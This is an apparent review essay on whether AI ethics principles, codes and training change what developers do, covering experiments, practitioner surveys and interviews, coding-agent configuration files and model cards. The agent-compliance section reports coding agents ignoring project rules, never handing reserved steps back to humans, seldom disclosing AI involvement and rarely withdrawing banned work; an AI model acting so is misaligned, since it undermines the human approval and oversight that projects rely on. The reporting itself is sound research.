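The control group is a separate problem that a larger sample would not solve. Everyone in it had read that the company had strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a general reminder, and nobody answered the questions without some mention of ethics. If any such mention makes people more careful, both groups would have become more careful.

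The ACM code also covers all of computing, and a text written for one kind of AI system might guide its builders better. However, most AI principles documents are no more specific than the ACM code, so this objection offers only a limited defense of them.

Finally, the answers were hypothetical, which could bias the result either way. Respondents risk nothing by choosing the honourable action in a questionnaire, so a code might change answers more easily than it changes conduct. But a code might have more effect at a real company if colleagues enforced it or took it seriously, which nobody at an imaginary company does.

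### Students who remembered Volkswagen

The other vignette based on a scandal was about software that evades a test. Volkswagen had programmed some diesel cars to emit less pollution when they detected an inspection. After the questionnaire, participants could say whether they recognised any news stories in the vignettes, and 19 students mentioned the Volkswagen case. None of those 19 had been willing to write the software, compared with 12 of the other 44 students (*p* = 0.013).

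McNamara and colleagues suggest that well-known cases may influence developers where a code does not. It's a reasonable idea for a new experiment, but theirs did not assign anyone to learn about Volkswagen. Students who follow the news may differ from their classmates in other ways, and a student who had just agreed to write the software may have been reluctant to mention the scandal afterwards. The professionals' answers are more worrying, since only one of the 105 mentioned Volkswagen and 42 were willing to write the software, including 21 of the 49 who had been given the code.

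### Research on business codes

McNamara's team modelled its experiment on *Can corporate codes of ethics influence behavior?* (Cleek and Leonard, 1998), in which 150 business students responded to seven scenarios. That study also concluded that codes had no influence on the students' decisions. Because the designs are so similar, the two null results support each other less than they seem to. In *The Effectiveness of Business Codes*, Kaptein and Schwartz (2008) noted that studies of students tend to be more negative than studies of managers and employees. They thought this might be because many student studies had participants make decisions immediately after reading a code, which they considered a simplistic view of how codes work.

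Kaptein and Schwartz reviewed 79 empirical studies. Of these, 35% found codes effective, 16% found a weak positive relationship, 33% found no significant relationship and 14% had mixed results. One study found that codes could do harm. These percentages don't settle whether codes work, because they give a small study that found nothing the same weight as a large one that found an effect. The studies' methods were also generally poor. In 61% of the studies, researchers asked people for their impressions, which tends to produce flattering answers. In a 1980 survey, 91% of managers said they were satisfied with their own company's code.

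Only five of the 79 were laboratory experiments. In one, Hegarty and Sims (1979) had 165 business students decide whether to pay kickbacks in a simulated marketing job. Some received a letter from the company's president supporting ethical behaviour, and others received one that did not mention ethics. The first group behaved more ethically. Unlike the ACM experiment, this one had a control group with no ethical message, which may be why it found an effect. But it also tested a letter from the head of the company rather than a professional association's code, so comparing the two experiments can't show whether the control group explains the different results.

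In another of the five studies, Laczniak and Inderrieden (1987) gave students a simulated in-tray of work and found that a code made a difference only if it came with sanctions. A questionnaire study by Ford and colleagues (1982) tested a code against pressure from a boss. Respondents imagined that their boss wanted them to sign a report showing a large profit and destroy the correct figures, which showed none. The researchers told one group that the company's code promised amnesty to an employee who told the boss's superior the truth, and the other group that the code did not cover the situation. The two groups' decisions differed by only 3%. Ford's team concluded that codes are not really effective, whereas Kaptein and Schwartz concluded only that the manager had more influence than the code.

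Studies of real companies avoid the artificial setting of experiments, but it is hard to establish cause from them. Mathews (1987) compared 485 American manufacturers and found a slight, non-significant link between having a code and facing fewer civil actions from federal regulators. But companies that expect legal trouble have a good reason to adopt a code, so an effective code could look useless in such a comparison. Following one organisation over time can instead make a code seem more effective than it is. Damage to company vehicles at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport fell by 25% in the six months after the airport introduced a code, but other changes may have contributed.

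Later work tends to suggest that a code's effect depends on the organisation. Schell-Busey (2009), in *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime*, statistically combined the results of earlier studies and found that codes, enforcement and support from top management all had significant positive effects on ethical decisions and behaviour. This method is better than counting the studies for and against an effect because it accounts for the size of each effect, though it cannot correct flaws in the original studies' designs. Kaptein (2011), in *Toward Effective Codes*, found that the existence of a code explained very little of the unethical behaviour people observed. A model that also included the code's content, how often and how well the company communicated it, and whether senior and local managers built it into the organisation explained 32%. Kaptein also identified conditions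 under which codes become counterproductive.

*Ethical codes of conduct and organizational context* (2001) found that people perceived less wrongdoing in organisations with corporate codes, while professional codes made no difference. Neither kind made people more likely to report misconduct. The ACM's code is a professional one, so this finding is consistent with the result that it did not change developers' answers. A company's own AI principles are closer to a corporate code and might have more effect. But the finding is a correlation, and companies that adopt codes may have behaved better to begin with.

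### Training and methods

If reading a code does little, a company might try teaching its staff instead. *Raising AI Ethics Awareness through an AI Ethics Quiz for Software Practitioners* (Pant, Hoda and McIntosh, 2024) describes two one-hour workshops at an Australian IT company, where 29 people took a quiz on AI dilemmas and then discussed the answers. Eighteen had no experience of developing AI. Before the quiz, 28% agreed they were confident about making ethical decisions on AI. Afterwards, 86% agreed they felt more confident about approaching ethical scenarios. Pant and colleagues report this as an increase of 59 percentage points.

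The subtraction is invalid because the two questions are different. Someone can feel more confident than she did an hour ago and still be unsure. The participants had also heard a 20-minute talk on AI ethics before they answered the first question, so the "before" figure does not describe untrained staff. They took the quiz only once, scoring 89% on average, and the study had no comparison group. The workshop may well have been useful, but the study measured how participants felt about it, not whether it changed their decisions.

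In *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice*, Vakkuri and Kemell (2019) studied five teams of Finnish undergraduates who had to use an ethics method called RESOLVEDD while designing prototypes of futuristic products in a ten-week course. RESOLVEDD is a nine-step procedure from business ethics for reaching and justifying a decision. The researchers interviewed each team after the course.

The students disliked the method. One team called it a burden that they remembered only after they had designed something. The same team found ordinary conversation more useful, and then had to "select some angle" to fit what they had discussed into the required form. Yet the teams did discuss misuse and lost jobs, and they left a written record of their decisions and reasons. At least one team changed its design. To prevent misuse, it decided to register its product biometrically so that only the owner could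 use it, though this raises a privacy problem. The method did less for accountability. Some teams passed responsibility to the user, or argued that they had built only a prototype.

Vakkuri and Kemell conclude that the mere presence of an ethical tool makes developers more responsible, even if they use it unwillingly. Their study cannot show this because it had only five student teams and no control group. Students who spent the same hours discussing their product without RESOLVEDD might have thought of the same risks. The researchers leave open whether any other method would have worked as well.

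### An experiment on what engineers build

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) avoided several of these problems. About 400 AI engineers each developed an algorithm to predict people's performance in mathematics. The researchers randomly varied the engineers' incentives, their training data, and their awareness or technical knowledge of AI ethics. They checked 8.2 million predictions against the actual performance of 20,000 people and randomly altered the inputs to test for bias. Because the study measured how the software behaved, engineers could not do well by giving respectable answers to a questionnaire.

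Biased training data caused most of the bias in the predictions. About a third of the benefit of better data came indirectly, because engineers with better data worked harder and responded more to incentives. This suggests that a company can greatly reduce bias by paying for representative data, but individual engineers may have no power to make that decision, and a code addressed to them would not cover it. However, the experiment did not test a principles document, and making engineers aware of ethical problems is only part of what such a document is meant to do.

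### Reading principles and having to apply them

No experiment has compared people who only read AI principles with people who had to apply them, but indirect evidence suggests that applying them has more effect. Reading a code had no detectable effect in the ACM experiment or in Cleek and Leonard's, while the students who had to use RESOLVEDD recorded their reasons and in at least one case changed a product. Similarly, in the business studies, codes seem to do more when managers support and enforce them.

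But the studies differ in much more than whether anyone had to apply the text. McNamara's participants spent a short time on a questionnaire, whereas the Finnish students spent ten weeks on a project, with regular sessions on the method. Perhaps the extra time made the difference, rather than the principles. A fair test would split developers into three groups, all building the same system. The first would read a set of principles. The second would have to write down how the system met each principle before a reviewer accepted it. The third would go through a review as long as the second group's that did not mention ethics. The researchers would then measure the finished systems, as Cowgill and colleagues did.

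Until someone runs that experiment, it is reasonable to expect a requirement to have more effect than a text alone, if only because a requirement makes someone spend time on the problem. But none of the five Finnish teams wanted to continue using the method after the course ended, so a company that relied on such a requirement would probably have to keep enforcing it.

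## What practitioners report about using principles

The ACM experiment measured what people said they would do in an imaginary job. Evidence about real jobs comes mostly from surveys and interviews with practitioners. Most respondents say they know the main principles and consider them often, but they tend to describe what they do in general terms. Staff who promote ethics inside companies say they often lack the authority to change a product.

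### Who has heard of the principles

Three surveys each cover the main principles as a group. Khan, Akbar and colleagues (2022), in *AI Ethics*, asked people to rate a list of principles and problems drawn from earlier research. Pant, Hoda and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics in the Age of AI*, asked which of the Australian government's eight AI principles people knew and how hard they found them to follow. Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer (2025), in *Ethics Practices in AI Development*, compared answers about nine principles across job roles and regions.

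| | Khan and colleagues | Pant and colleagues | Baldwin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | September 2021 to April 2022 | October 2022 to February 2023 | August to September 2024 |
| Respondents | 99 in 20 countries | 100, mostly in Europe, Africa and North America | 414 in 43 countries, of whom 307 had developed AI |
| Recruitment | Industry contacts, law forums, social media | 83 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research; 17 through social media | 276 through Prolific; 138 through online forums and social media |
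| Experience | 48% had three to five years | 71% had two years or less | About 60% had two years or more |
| Leading principle | Transparency: 78% agreed that it matters | Privacy: 64% knew of it | Privacy: 92% of those who had developed AI were at least "somewhat familiar" with it |

In the survey by Pant and colleagues, 64 of the 100 participants ticked privacy as a principle they were aware of. The published figure is 18%, but the percentages for the different principles add up to 100, so they are shares of all the boxes ticked, not shares of people. They fit a total of 355 ticks, of which 64 were for privacy and 12 for "all". By the same calculation, 63 participants had learned about AI ethics through workplace rules and policies, and 54 through the news. Many employers therefore seem to have some internal rule about ethics, though it need not have come from a published set of principles.

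The "lawmakers" in the subtitle of Khan and colleagues' paper are legal practitioners, not legislators, and they made up 29% of the sample. Respondents' agreement with a ready-made list of principles is not very informative, because few people would say that transparency or privacy doesn't matter. Their answers about problems are more informative. Although 77% said their organisations considered ethics in AI work or were developing policies on it, 82% agreed that a lack of ethical knowledge was a problem.

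Baldwin and colleagues did not mention ethics when they recruited people, so they probably attracted fewer ethics enthusiasts than a survey advertised as being about ethics would. Managers reported the most familiarity with the principles. Security staff reported the least, except on privacy and preventing harm. But after the team corrected for multiple comparisons, the only difference in familiarity that remained statistically significant was that women reported more than men.

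The regional results come from very small groups. Among requirements analysts, who specify what a system has to do, 8 of 9 Europeans (89%) made privacy a priority, compared with 10 of 15 North Americans (67%). Analysts elsewhere most often chose democracy and the rule of law (5 of 8, or 62.5%).

### What they say they do, and what they can describe

Early evidence on whether practitioners used principles was discouraging. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with six people at five companies that developed AI. All six called ethics useful to their organisation but said that their AI development practices did not take it into account. Part of the trouble was the word "ethics", which one chief technology officer avoided because everyone understood it differently. Questions about practical matters, such as whether developers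 could trace how a system worked, showed that all five companies were concerned about transparency and that three had clearly done something about it.

Five years later, practitioners gave very different answers. Among Baldwin and colleagues' respondents who had developed AI, 68% said they considered ethics principles "always" or "often" in their work, and only 12% "rarely" or "never". Practice may have improved much less than this suggests. It's easier for an individual to say that she considers a principle than that her company's development process includes it, and she has an obvious reason to give the respectable answer. The six earlier interviewees are also too few to provide a baseline.

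Job role seems to affect how often people say they use principles more than how well they know them. It accounted for about 16% of the variation in how often people said they considered principles, but only 3% of the variation in familiarity. People who knew more about official frameworks such as the EU's AI Act also said they considered principles more often. Baldwin and colleagues conclude that such knowledge drives ethical practice, but their survey cannot show this. People who already care about ethics may be more likely to read up on the law, and people who rate themselves highly on one question may do the same on others.

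Practitioners' descriptions of how they use principles are better evidence than their ratings of how effective that use is. In the same survey, 115 developers described how they build principles into their code. Twenty-two named methods for handling data, such as resampling it to reduce bias, while others mentioned compulsory courses or following guidelines. When managers described how they kept their teams to the principles, four mentioned developing guidelines and one mentioned red teams, groups that attack a company's own systems to find faults. Yet 57% of managers rated their company's use of principles as moderately or extremely effective. Only 52% said that their company regularly audited its AI systems for compliance, so at least a few of the favourable ratings came from managers who did not report regular audits.

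Developers who give the same "yes" can also be doing quite different work. About 65% said that their company assessed the ethical risks and impacts of its products, but one described security checks on finished software and another wrote only "peer reviews". Anonymity sometimes made people more candid. An AI researcher, describing what went into the ethics statements of academic papers, began "Honestly I lie" and admitted to repeating the same two sentences each time. If researchers had been asked only whether they write such statements, this one's answer would have counted as a success.

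*AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 21 people who work with AI at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The interviewers gave each person a summary of the government's principles in advance, then asked which three or four mattered most in their work and what they did about them. Reliability and safety came up in 19 interviews, transparency in 18, privacy in 17 and fairness in 10. Human-centred values, such as respect for people's autonomy, came up in only 3.

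Interviewees could name techniques that fit the principles, such as removing personal details from data, or training a shared model while each institution keeps its own records. But people may use such techniques for other reasons. One interviewee described splitting genomic data across several machines, which helps to protect privacy, but said researchers do it because it is faster. They would have done it without any published principle. Some interviewees may also have matched existing habits to the list of principles, since they had all just read it.

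### Staff who promote ethics inside companies

Practitioners' accounts of applying AI principles are less positive than the survey results. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations in late 2019. Fourteen worked on their projects alone, and 11 did so as volunteers, outside their official jobs. They most often described employers that acted only under outside pressure. Some got attention in meetings by asking what would happen if ProPublica, the news organisation that had investigated COMPAS, found out about a problem. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models due for release.

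Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, 21 of whom worked on AI ethics, mostly at technology companies. The paper calls these workers "ethics entrepreneurs" because their companies give them a goal without the authority to enforce it, so they have to win over one product team at a time. Colleagues were usually friendly but did not commit time or money as a result. One interviewee, Dave (the names are pseudonyms), found out who had the most influence on a team before presenting results to it. Another, Kate, rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to engineers and instead offered to help them make a better product.

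This arrangement puts the risk on individuals. Companies promote people for launching products and improving metrics, so an employee who delays a launch may damage her career as well as annoy her colleagues. Dave had started the ethics work at a previous company. He left because he expected that he would have to be the whistleblower, with no protection, if a serious problem surfaced around a launch. Several interviewees cited Timnit Gebru, a black computer scientist whose departure from Google in 2020 was widely reported, as evidence that staff from marginalised groups run the greatest risk. Ayesha, another interviewee, said such staff are also often the most committed because they have experienced discrimination themselves.

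A newer survey, *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (Olson, Fischer and colleagues, 2025), asked 217 software practitioners, not all of them in AI, whether they could intervene when they noticed an ethical problem. Practitioners often lacked support, but women, disabled people and people of colour reported more problems and felt more able to deal with them. This doesn't contradict the earlier study, because someone can feel able to speak up and still be penalised for it. The differences between groups are hard to interpret because more than half the sample were either white men from the Global North (62) or black women from the Global South (61), so differences of race and sex are mixed up with differences between countries and employers.

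Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 professionals to get 25 interviews. Many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the staff with the worst stories may have been the least free to tell them. On the other hand, the researchers told interviewees that they were interested in barriers and challenges, which invites complaints, and people who promote ethics for a living may notice every argument they lose. These interviews may therefore be biased against employers, whereas surveys of practitioners are probably biased in their favor.

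Some of the evidence comes from people other than the advocates. Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Academics had repeatedly criticised one director's part of another large firm for racial bias in its algorithms, but he said he had never needed to consult the firm's fairness team because ethical problems "rarely surface" in a well-managed company.

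### One concern, step by step

James, a doctoral student, told Ali and colleagues about a three-month internship at a large company whose business depended on keeping users engaged. His account shows how a concern can fail without anyone rejecting it.

1. *The concern.* James's team was looking into whether the company's platform contributed to harm in the real world. The possible remedy was "friction", which meant deliberately slowing down or limiting parts of the product.
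2. *The test.* Friction would reduce engagement, the company's main measure of success. The team therefore had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving the product alone than by limiting it.
3. *The evidence.* To show this, the team had to trace harm back to the platform and put a price on it. The company's data systems were poorly suited to such work, and James saw no sufficiently strong evidence while he was there.
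4. *The managers.* Because of constant reorganisation, the team had three bosses in three months. James could not find out what earlier staff had learned, or which projects they had already tried.
5. *The decision.* James mentioned no meeting at which a manager ruled against friction. Without proof that it would pay, the company carried on putting engagement first.

The burden of proof decided the outcome. If James's employer had applied the test of benefits against risks in Google's 2018 principles, the people who wanted to keep the product as it was would have had to justify that choice. This is only one intern's account, though, and his managers might have replied that the evidence of harm was weak.

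### The recurring obstacles

Practitioners describe similar obstacles across these studies, but the evidence is much better for some than for others.

| Obstacle | Surveys | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Vague wording | Pant and colleagues: 20 of 100 had trouble turning principles into practice | Ali and colleagues: engineers asked for a target that nobody could give them |
| Release deadlines and lack of time | Pant and colleagues: 14 of 100 | Rakova and colleagues; Ali and colleagues |
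| Missing authority | Baldwin and colleagues: managers named several different parties as responsible | Rakova and colleagues; Ali and colleagues |
| Metrics that reward other things | Pant and colleagues: one participant saw "no real incentive" | Rakova and colleagues, from most interviewees; Ali and colleagues |
| Suppliers and clients who pass responsibility on | Baldwin and colleagues: one manager | No clear case |

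Pant and colleagues write that "most of the participants" had trouble with translating principles into practice, with lack of time and with cost. But they list or quote 20, 14 and 14 participants out of 100 for these problems, which doesn't support "most". The question was open-ended, so others may have had the same trouble without mentioning it.

The interviews show why vague wording matters. When one of Ali and colleagues' interviewees recommended software for measuring fairness, engineers asked him what score they had to reach: "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?" He often had no answer, and as with the two lenders, a principle that only requires fairness does not provide one.

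Deadlines make this worse, because product teams tend to consult ethics staff late, after they have trained a model and when any major change would delay the launch. Gabriel, who had a background in philosophy, thought most of the resulting anger would disappear if ethics staff joined a project at the start. Interviewees who had worked that way agreed it went better. A company could therefore reduce this obstacle without moving release dates.

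Authority is harder to supply. Morgan, a former engineer, said that sometimes no vice-president would defend a team that was delaying someone's launch. A data scientist who volunteered for ethics work told Rakova and colleagues that more senior people made the decisions and were not open to scrutiny. Baldwin and colleagues' survey asked managers who was responsible for following the principles and allowed more than one answer. Some 64% named the development team and the same share named upper management, but only 43% named an ethics committee.

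Most of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees said that their companies had no metric that captured the effect of their work, so they had to describe it in terms of clicks, new users or lost customers. Dave believed that it would have "changed everything" if the chief executive had made ethics or fairness one of the company's main targets. Perhaps it would, but Ali and colleagues found that trying to measure ethics took time that staff could have spent improving products. A poor measure might also encourage teams to improve only the score.

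The evidence that suppliers pass responsibility on is limited. One manager in Baldwin and colleagues' survey said that the company builds what clients require and "cannot control the end usage". In the same survey, checking outside suppliers was the least popular way to prevent leaks of personal data. The problem may well be common, since many developers now build on models that another company has trained, but to study it, researchers would have to interview both the supplier and the customer about the same product.

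### What seems to help

Neither Rakova and colleagues nor Ali and colleagues report a case in which an employee stopped a product by citing the company's published principles. The help their interviewees describe came mainly from procedures. At a few companies, staff had to complete an impact assessment at the start of each project, and any product classed as a "sensitive use" needed a committee's approval. Interviewees liked this system because it caught problems that untrained staff would miss. It also gives an employee better grounds to object, since she only has to persuade a product manager that the product is a sensitive use, not that ethics matters.

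At CSIRO, the principle of privacy was backed by a procedure, the privacy impact assessment, and this added work to at least one project. An interviewee told Sanderson and colleagues that the team had needed to manage the client's expectations about the extra work.

Rakova and colleagues found other aids at a minority of organisations, including internal review boards, a way to raise problems with senior management, and ways to hold teams to their promises. At their workshop at a machine learning conference, 13 small groups discussed an imaginary AI company. James's team had no power to veto AI systems, but several of the workshop groups wanted to give that power to people at many levels, from ordinary employees to board members, and to make any decision to stop work final.

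Many developers still want written guidance. In Baldwin and colleagues' survey, 60% said access to ethical guidelines and best practices would help them, and 55% wanted to work with ethicists and legal experts. Developers also seem to apply principles readily when no launch is at stake. *AI Ethics Unwrapped* (2025), from the German internet research centre CAIS, describes workshops in which developers designed AI tools for hypothetical uses. Ethics strongly influenced their designs, and they added technical safeguards for users and other people affected. The researchers based the study on ethics guidelines, so the results may not reflect how developers work on an ordinary day. But the results are consistent with the interviewees' view that lack of knowledge is not the main problem.

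None of the researchers in these cases measured whether the people affected by a product were better off. A committee might improve products or just produce paperwork, and its members are poorly placed to tell which. Ali and colleagues' interviewees had mixed feelings about checklists for this reason. They doubted that a checklist alone would change a product, but thought it could bring in expert reviewers who might.

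Many of the same interviewees wanted regulation, both for its penalties and because a legal standard would give engineers a target. Some worried that uniform rules could do harm, for example by requiring every platform to collect demographic data about its users. One of the developers Vakkuri and colleagues interviewed in 2019 already worked under strict rules at a small medical software company. The developer said the requirements on data and quality were so clear that the company thought about ethics even less than it otherwise would. This may protect patients well enough if the regulator has identified the right risks.

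## Principles found in engineering files

Researchers can also study the files developers write while building software. Developers have less reason to try to look respectable in these files than in a survey, and version control records who changed each line and when. But the files seldom include developers' reasons for their choices, and most of those available to researchers come from open-source projects, so they reveal little about work inside companies.

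Agent configuration files and model cards have received the most attention. An agent configuration file contains instructions for a coding agent, an AI system that takes a programming task in ordinary language, then plans, writes and runs the code with little supervision. Developers keep the file in the project's repository, which stores the code and its history. A model card describes an AI model to potential users, including its purpose, how its developers trained it, how well it performs and where it fails.

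### What developers tell coding agents

In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) searched 40,079 configuration files from 8,893 repositories on GitHub, the main site for sharing open-source code. They looked for instructions that matched any of the Australian government's eight AI ethics principles, which they chose partly because each has a one-sentence definition.

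The team split the files into 229,816 sections and used two language models to check each section for matches with the eight principles. A file counted as ethics-related if either model found a match in any section. Three of the researchers annotated 1,055 files and set aside 962 of them to test the models. In results weighted to represent the whole collection, about 85% of the flagged files were ethics-related, and the models caught about 89% of all ethics-related files. Requiring both models to agree would have reduced false alarms but lowered the share of ethics-related files caught to 68%.

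The models flagged 15,808 files (39.4%), and 61.5% of repositories had at least one flagged file. False positives and missed files nearly cancel out, since 39.4% × 0.85/0.89 is about 38%. The researchers then read a sample of 702 extracts to see what developers were asking for.

| Principle | Share of all files | Most common type of instruction (share of the sample for that principle) |
|---|---|---|
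| Accountability | 20.6% | Get a human's approval before acting (60%) |
| Transparency and explainability | 16.0% | Explain actions, decisions and consequences (60%) |
| Privacy protection and security | 15.1% | Keep passwords and other sensitive data from leaking (62%) |
| Reliability and safety | 14.4% | Avoid damaging anything while working (38%) |
| Fairness | 5.6% | Support different languages and regions (42%) |
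| Contestability | 1.2% | Let people challenge the agent's decisions (54%) |
| Human-centred values | 1.2% | Leave the thinking and writing to people (45%) |
| Human, social and environmental wellbeing | 0.6% | Avoid burdening the project's community (37%) |

Accountability in these files mostly means that the agent must stop and ask a human. Of the 95 files in the sample that address accountability, 57 required a human's approval before certain steps, such as deleting files or publishing code, and 41% told the agent to let a human decide when a task was unclear or something failed. Only 15 asked a human to review the finished work. This is weak oversight, because a developer who approves a plan to change the login page has not checked whether the new code is secure.

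Transparency changes even more. The Australian principle is that people should know when AI is affecting them or dealing with them. In the files, it mostly means that the agent should report honestly to the developers it works for. One developer warned an agent that its output "has been compiled, not tested - do not call it working or verified". Only 15 of the 95 transparency files dealt with whether other people could tell that AI had done the work, and in six of those the developers told the agent to remove the traces. The 16.0% includes these six, so it measures how often developers address transparency, even when they want less of it.

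Fairness usually ranks near the top in surveys of principles documents, but here it is a distant fifth and has a narrower meaning. The 93 fairness files in the sample were about translation, access for disabled people and plain language for non-experts, and none was about discrimination. With a sample of that size, the true share could still be about 3%. Treude, Baltes and Cheong (2026), in *Operationalizing Ethics for AI Agents*, found one instruction about discrimination in an earlier search of 25 repositories. It gave the agent a list of names, including John Smith and Lakshmi Patel, and told it to check whether people with the same qualifications got different results. Perhaps few open-source projects make decisions about people, so most would have no use for such a test.

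### Whose interests the files mention

Of the extracts, 57% mentioned developers, project maintainers or other members of the project's community, and 20% mentioned the software's end users or society. The second figure is probably too high for configuration files in general, because Gao and colleagues sampled similar numbers of files for each principle, which over-represents the rare principles. Society and the environment appeared almost only under wellbeing, which supplied about a tenth of the sample but matches fewer than one file in a hundred. End users were prominent only under fairness.

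Even the wellbeing instructions often protect the project's own volunteers. One project limited agents to ten proposed changes per day per operator so that human reviewers could keep up. Exceptions included a rule that a gliding computer's display should not encourage pilots to stare at the screen.

The researchers recorded only people the text explicitly mentioned, which understates the benefit to everyone else. For example, an instruction to keep passwords out of the code protects customers even if the developer doesn't mention them. Still, most of these instructions protect a software project from its own agent, whereas a principles document such as Australia's is meant to protect the public from AI.

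### Ethics or good engineering

An instruction can match a principle even if its writer never read the principle. Programmers kept passwords out of shared code long before governments published AI principles, and they would test their software even if no document mentioned reliability. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that the content matches. A few instructions come with a reason, which isn't always an ethical one. One developer blocked a command that discards unsaved changes because it had repeatedly destroyed people's work.

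The interviewers at CSIRO had the same problem, but they could at least ask about motives. With a file, the best evidence is usually wording that a developer probably wouldn't have used without seeing a principles document. Treude and colleagues found a file that told the agent to follow "all guidelines for ethical AI", keep a human in the loop, take accountability for changes and be transparent. The vocabulary clearly comes from AI ethics, but the developer did not say which guidelines to follow, and it is hard to see how the sentence would change what an agent does. The instructions on passwords and testing are much more useful, but nothing in them shows where they came from.

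### Whether agents follow the instructions

McMillan (2026) points out in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* that a configuration file has no built-in way to confirm that an agent has followed it. Gao and colleagues did not test whether agents follow these files, but others have tested agents on similar rules, with mixed results.

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared instructions in real projects with the code that agents later wrote there. Agents always followed 54% of the 2,053 instructions and never followed 37%. These figures are rough because half of the instructions applied to three or fewer recorded changes, and only 71% of the compliance-checking scripts in a sample the team inspected worked correctly. The method also requires evidence in the code, so it can't show whether an agent asked for permission first.

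*A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tested rules closer to the ethical instructions. It gave four agents 106 programming tasks from 49 projects that had rules about AI contributions. Some projects required agents to disclose that AI had done the work, run certain checks, or leave a step to a human, while others banned AI contributions altogether. Without intervention, the agents disclosed AI's involvement in 17% to 40% of the relevant runs and carried out the required checks in 4% to 92%, depending on the agent. They also never left the reserved step to a human and never refused to contribute because of a ban.

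Agents broke the rules partly because they rarely looked for them. When a rule was in a file that agents did not load automatically, they opened that file in only 12 of 347 runs. Even when told about a rule, agents did not always comply. After the researchers sent one message naming the rule that an agent had broken, compliance rose to at least 90% for checks and to between 55% and 97% for disclosure, but no agent withdrew banned work in more than 23% of cases. Only one agent handed back any of the reserved steps, in three of nine attempts.

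This result is discouraging because the rule about leaving a step to a human resembles the approval requirement common in configuration files. But it rests on nine or ten runs per agent, and zero out of nine is compatible with a true rate of about a third.

Compliance also depends on the rule's wording and the model. Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, added one harmless rule to the configuration files in 86 tasks, requiring a short comment in every function the agent changed. Claude Opus 5 complied in 64% to 78% of sessions, depending on the phrasing. Claude Sonnet 5 ranged from 17% to 72%, and two models with downloadable weights never exceeded 21%. Three of the four models followed a rule beginning with "if" less often than a direct instruction. Many rules about asking for approval are conditional, since the agent has to recognise that a task is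 unclear before it stops to ask.

Developers can use permission settings, or small programs called hooks, to block an action or make the software wait for approval without relying on the agent's cooperation. These come much closer to enforcement than a sentence in a text file does. Yet settings, hooks and files that connect agents to outside tools make up only 1.4% of the ethics-related files that Gao and colleagues found. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the models could have missed ethical limits written as code.

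### What model cards leave out

Model cards have a clearer connection with ethics because the format, which researchers at Google proposed in 2019, includes a section on ethical considerations. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, made the format standard. Many developers have adopted it but leave out most of the ethical content.

*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared the requirements in ethical guidelines with what developers publish. It analysed 26 guidelines, three documentation formats, three earlier studies of model cards and ten published cards, and listed 43 ethical requirements. The European Commission's assessment list alone contained 34 of them. Five cards praised in earlier studies covered 13 between them, and five for models trending in early 2025 covered 11.

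The cards were good at describing what a model could do and how to use it, but none explained how a user could understand the model's reasons for an output, or how a human could override it. Some mentioned possible bias but gave no details of how the developers had looked for it. Some omissions are reasonable. For example, telling people that they are dealing with an AI is usually the job of the company that builds a product on the model. Ten cards are far too few to estimate how common any omission is.

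Larger studies show that model cards cover technical details more often than limitations or bias. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined all 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face in October 2022. Of these, 74% had a section on training, 17% on limitations and 2% on environmental impact. More than half of the models on the site had no card. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found a similar imbalance in 100 more recent cards. Over 90% described the model's architecture, about 60% mentioned bias or fairness, often superficially, and about 20% covered interpretability.

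The difference between 17% and 60% does not reliably show progress, because the categories are different and the 100 selected cards may be better than average. The 2022 figures are also old. Hugging Face had about 75,000 models then and almost 2.7 million by February 2026, according to *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

Automated counts can also be wrong. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) covers about 98,000 Hugging Face models and reports a safety risk assessment for 10%, energy consumption for 0.02%, and an intended use for none. Nearly all the cards that Puhlfürß and colleagues read stated an intended use, so the extraction software probably missed that information and may have missed other information too.

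Even when a card covers an ethical subject, its developer may not have thought about it. Of the 639 environmental sections that Liang and colleagues found, 542 matched text that model-building software inserts automatically. Without those, only 0.3% of cards had such a section. In *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2024) noticed that many projects had copied identical passages on ethics from one another. In the 265 documents they studied after removing duplicates, developers typically stated risks briefly and offered few usable remedies. A template can still be valuable, since one put emissions figures on hundreds of cards, but the copies, like copied lists of principles, are not independent of one another.

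### How a study could show influence

To show that a published principle changed what developers write, researchers need to know what the developers would have written without it. They can start by comparing files from before and after an organisation adopts a document, but files may change for other reasons, such as new tools or a well-publicised accident. A comparison group of organisations that did not adopt the document can account for changes that affect everyone.

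Liang and colleagues wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, then compared the change in those models' downloads with the change for 92 similar models that they left alone. Downloads rose moderately more for the models with new cards.

The same method would work for principles. Suppose a foundation that oversees many open-source projects adopts a document requiring developers to disclose AI's involvement. Over the next six months, the share of its projects whose configuration files include an instruction to disclose it rises from 10% to 30%. In similar projects outside the foundation, the share rises from 10% to 22%. The estimated effect is (30 − 10) − (22 − 10) = 8 percentage points, compared with the 20 that a before-and-after comparison would suggest.

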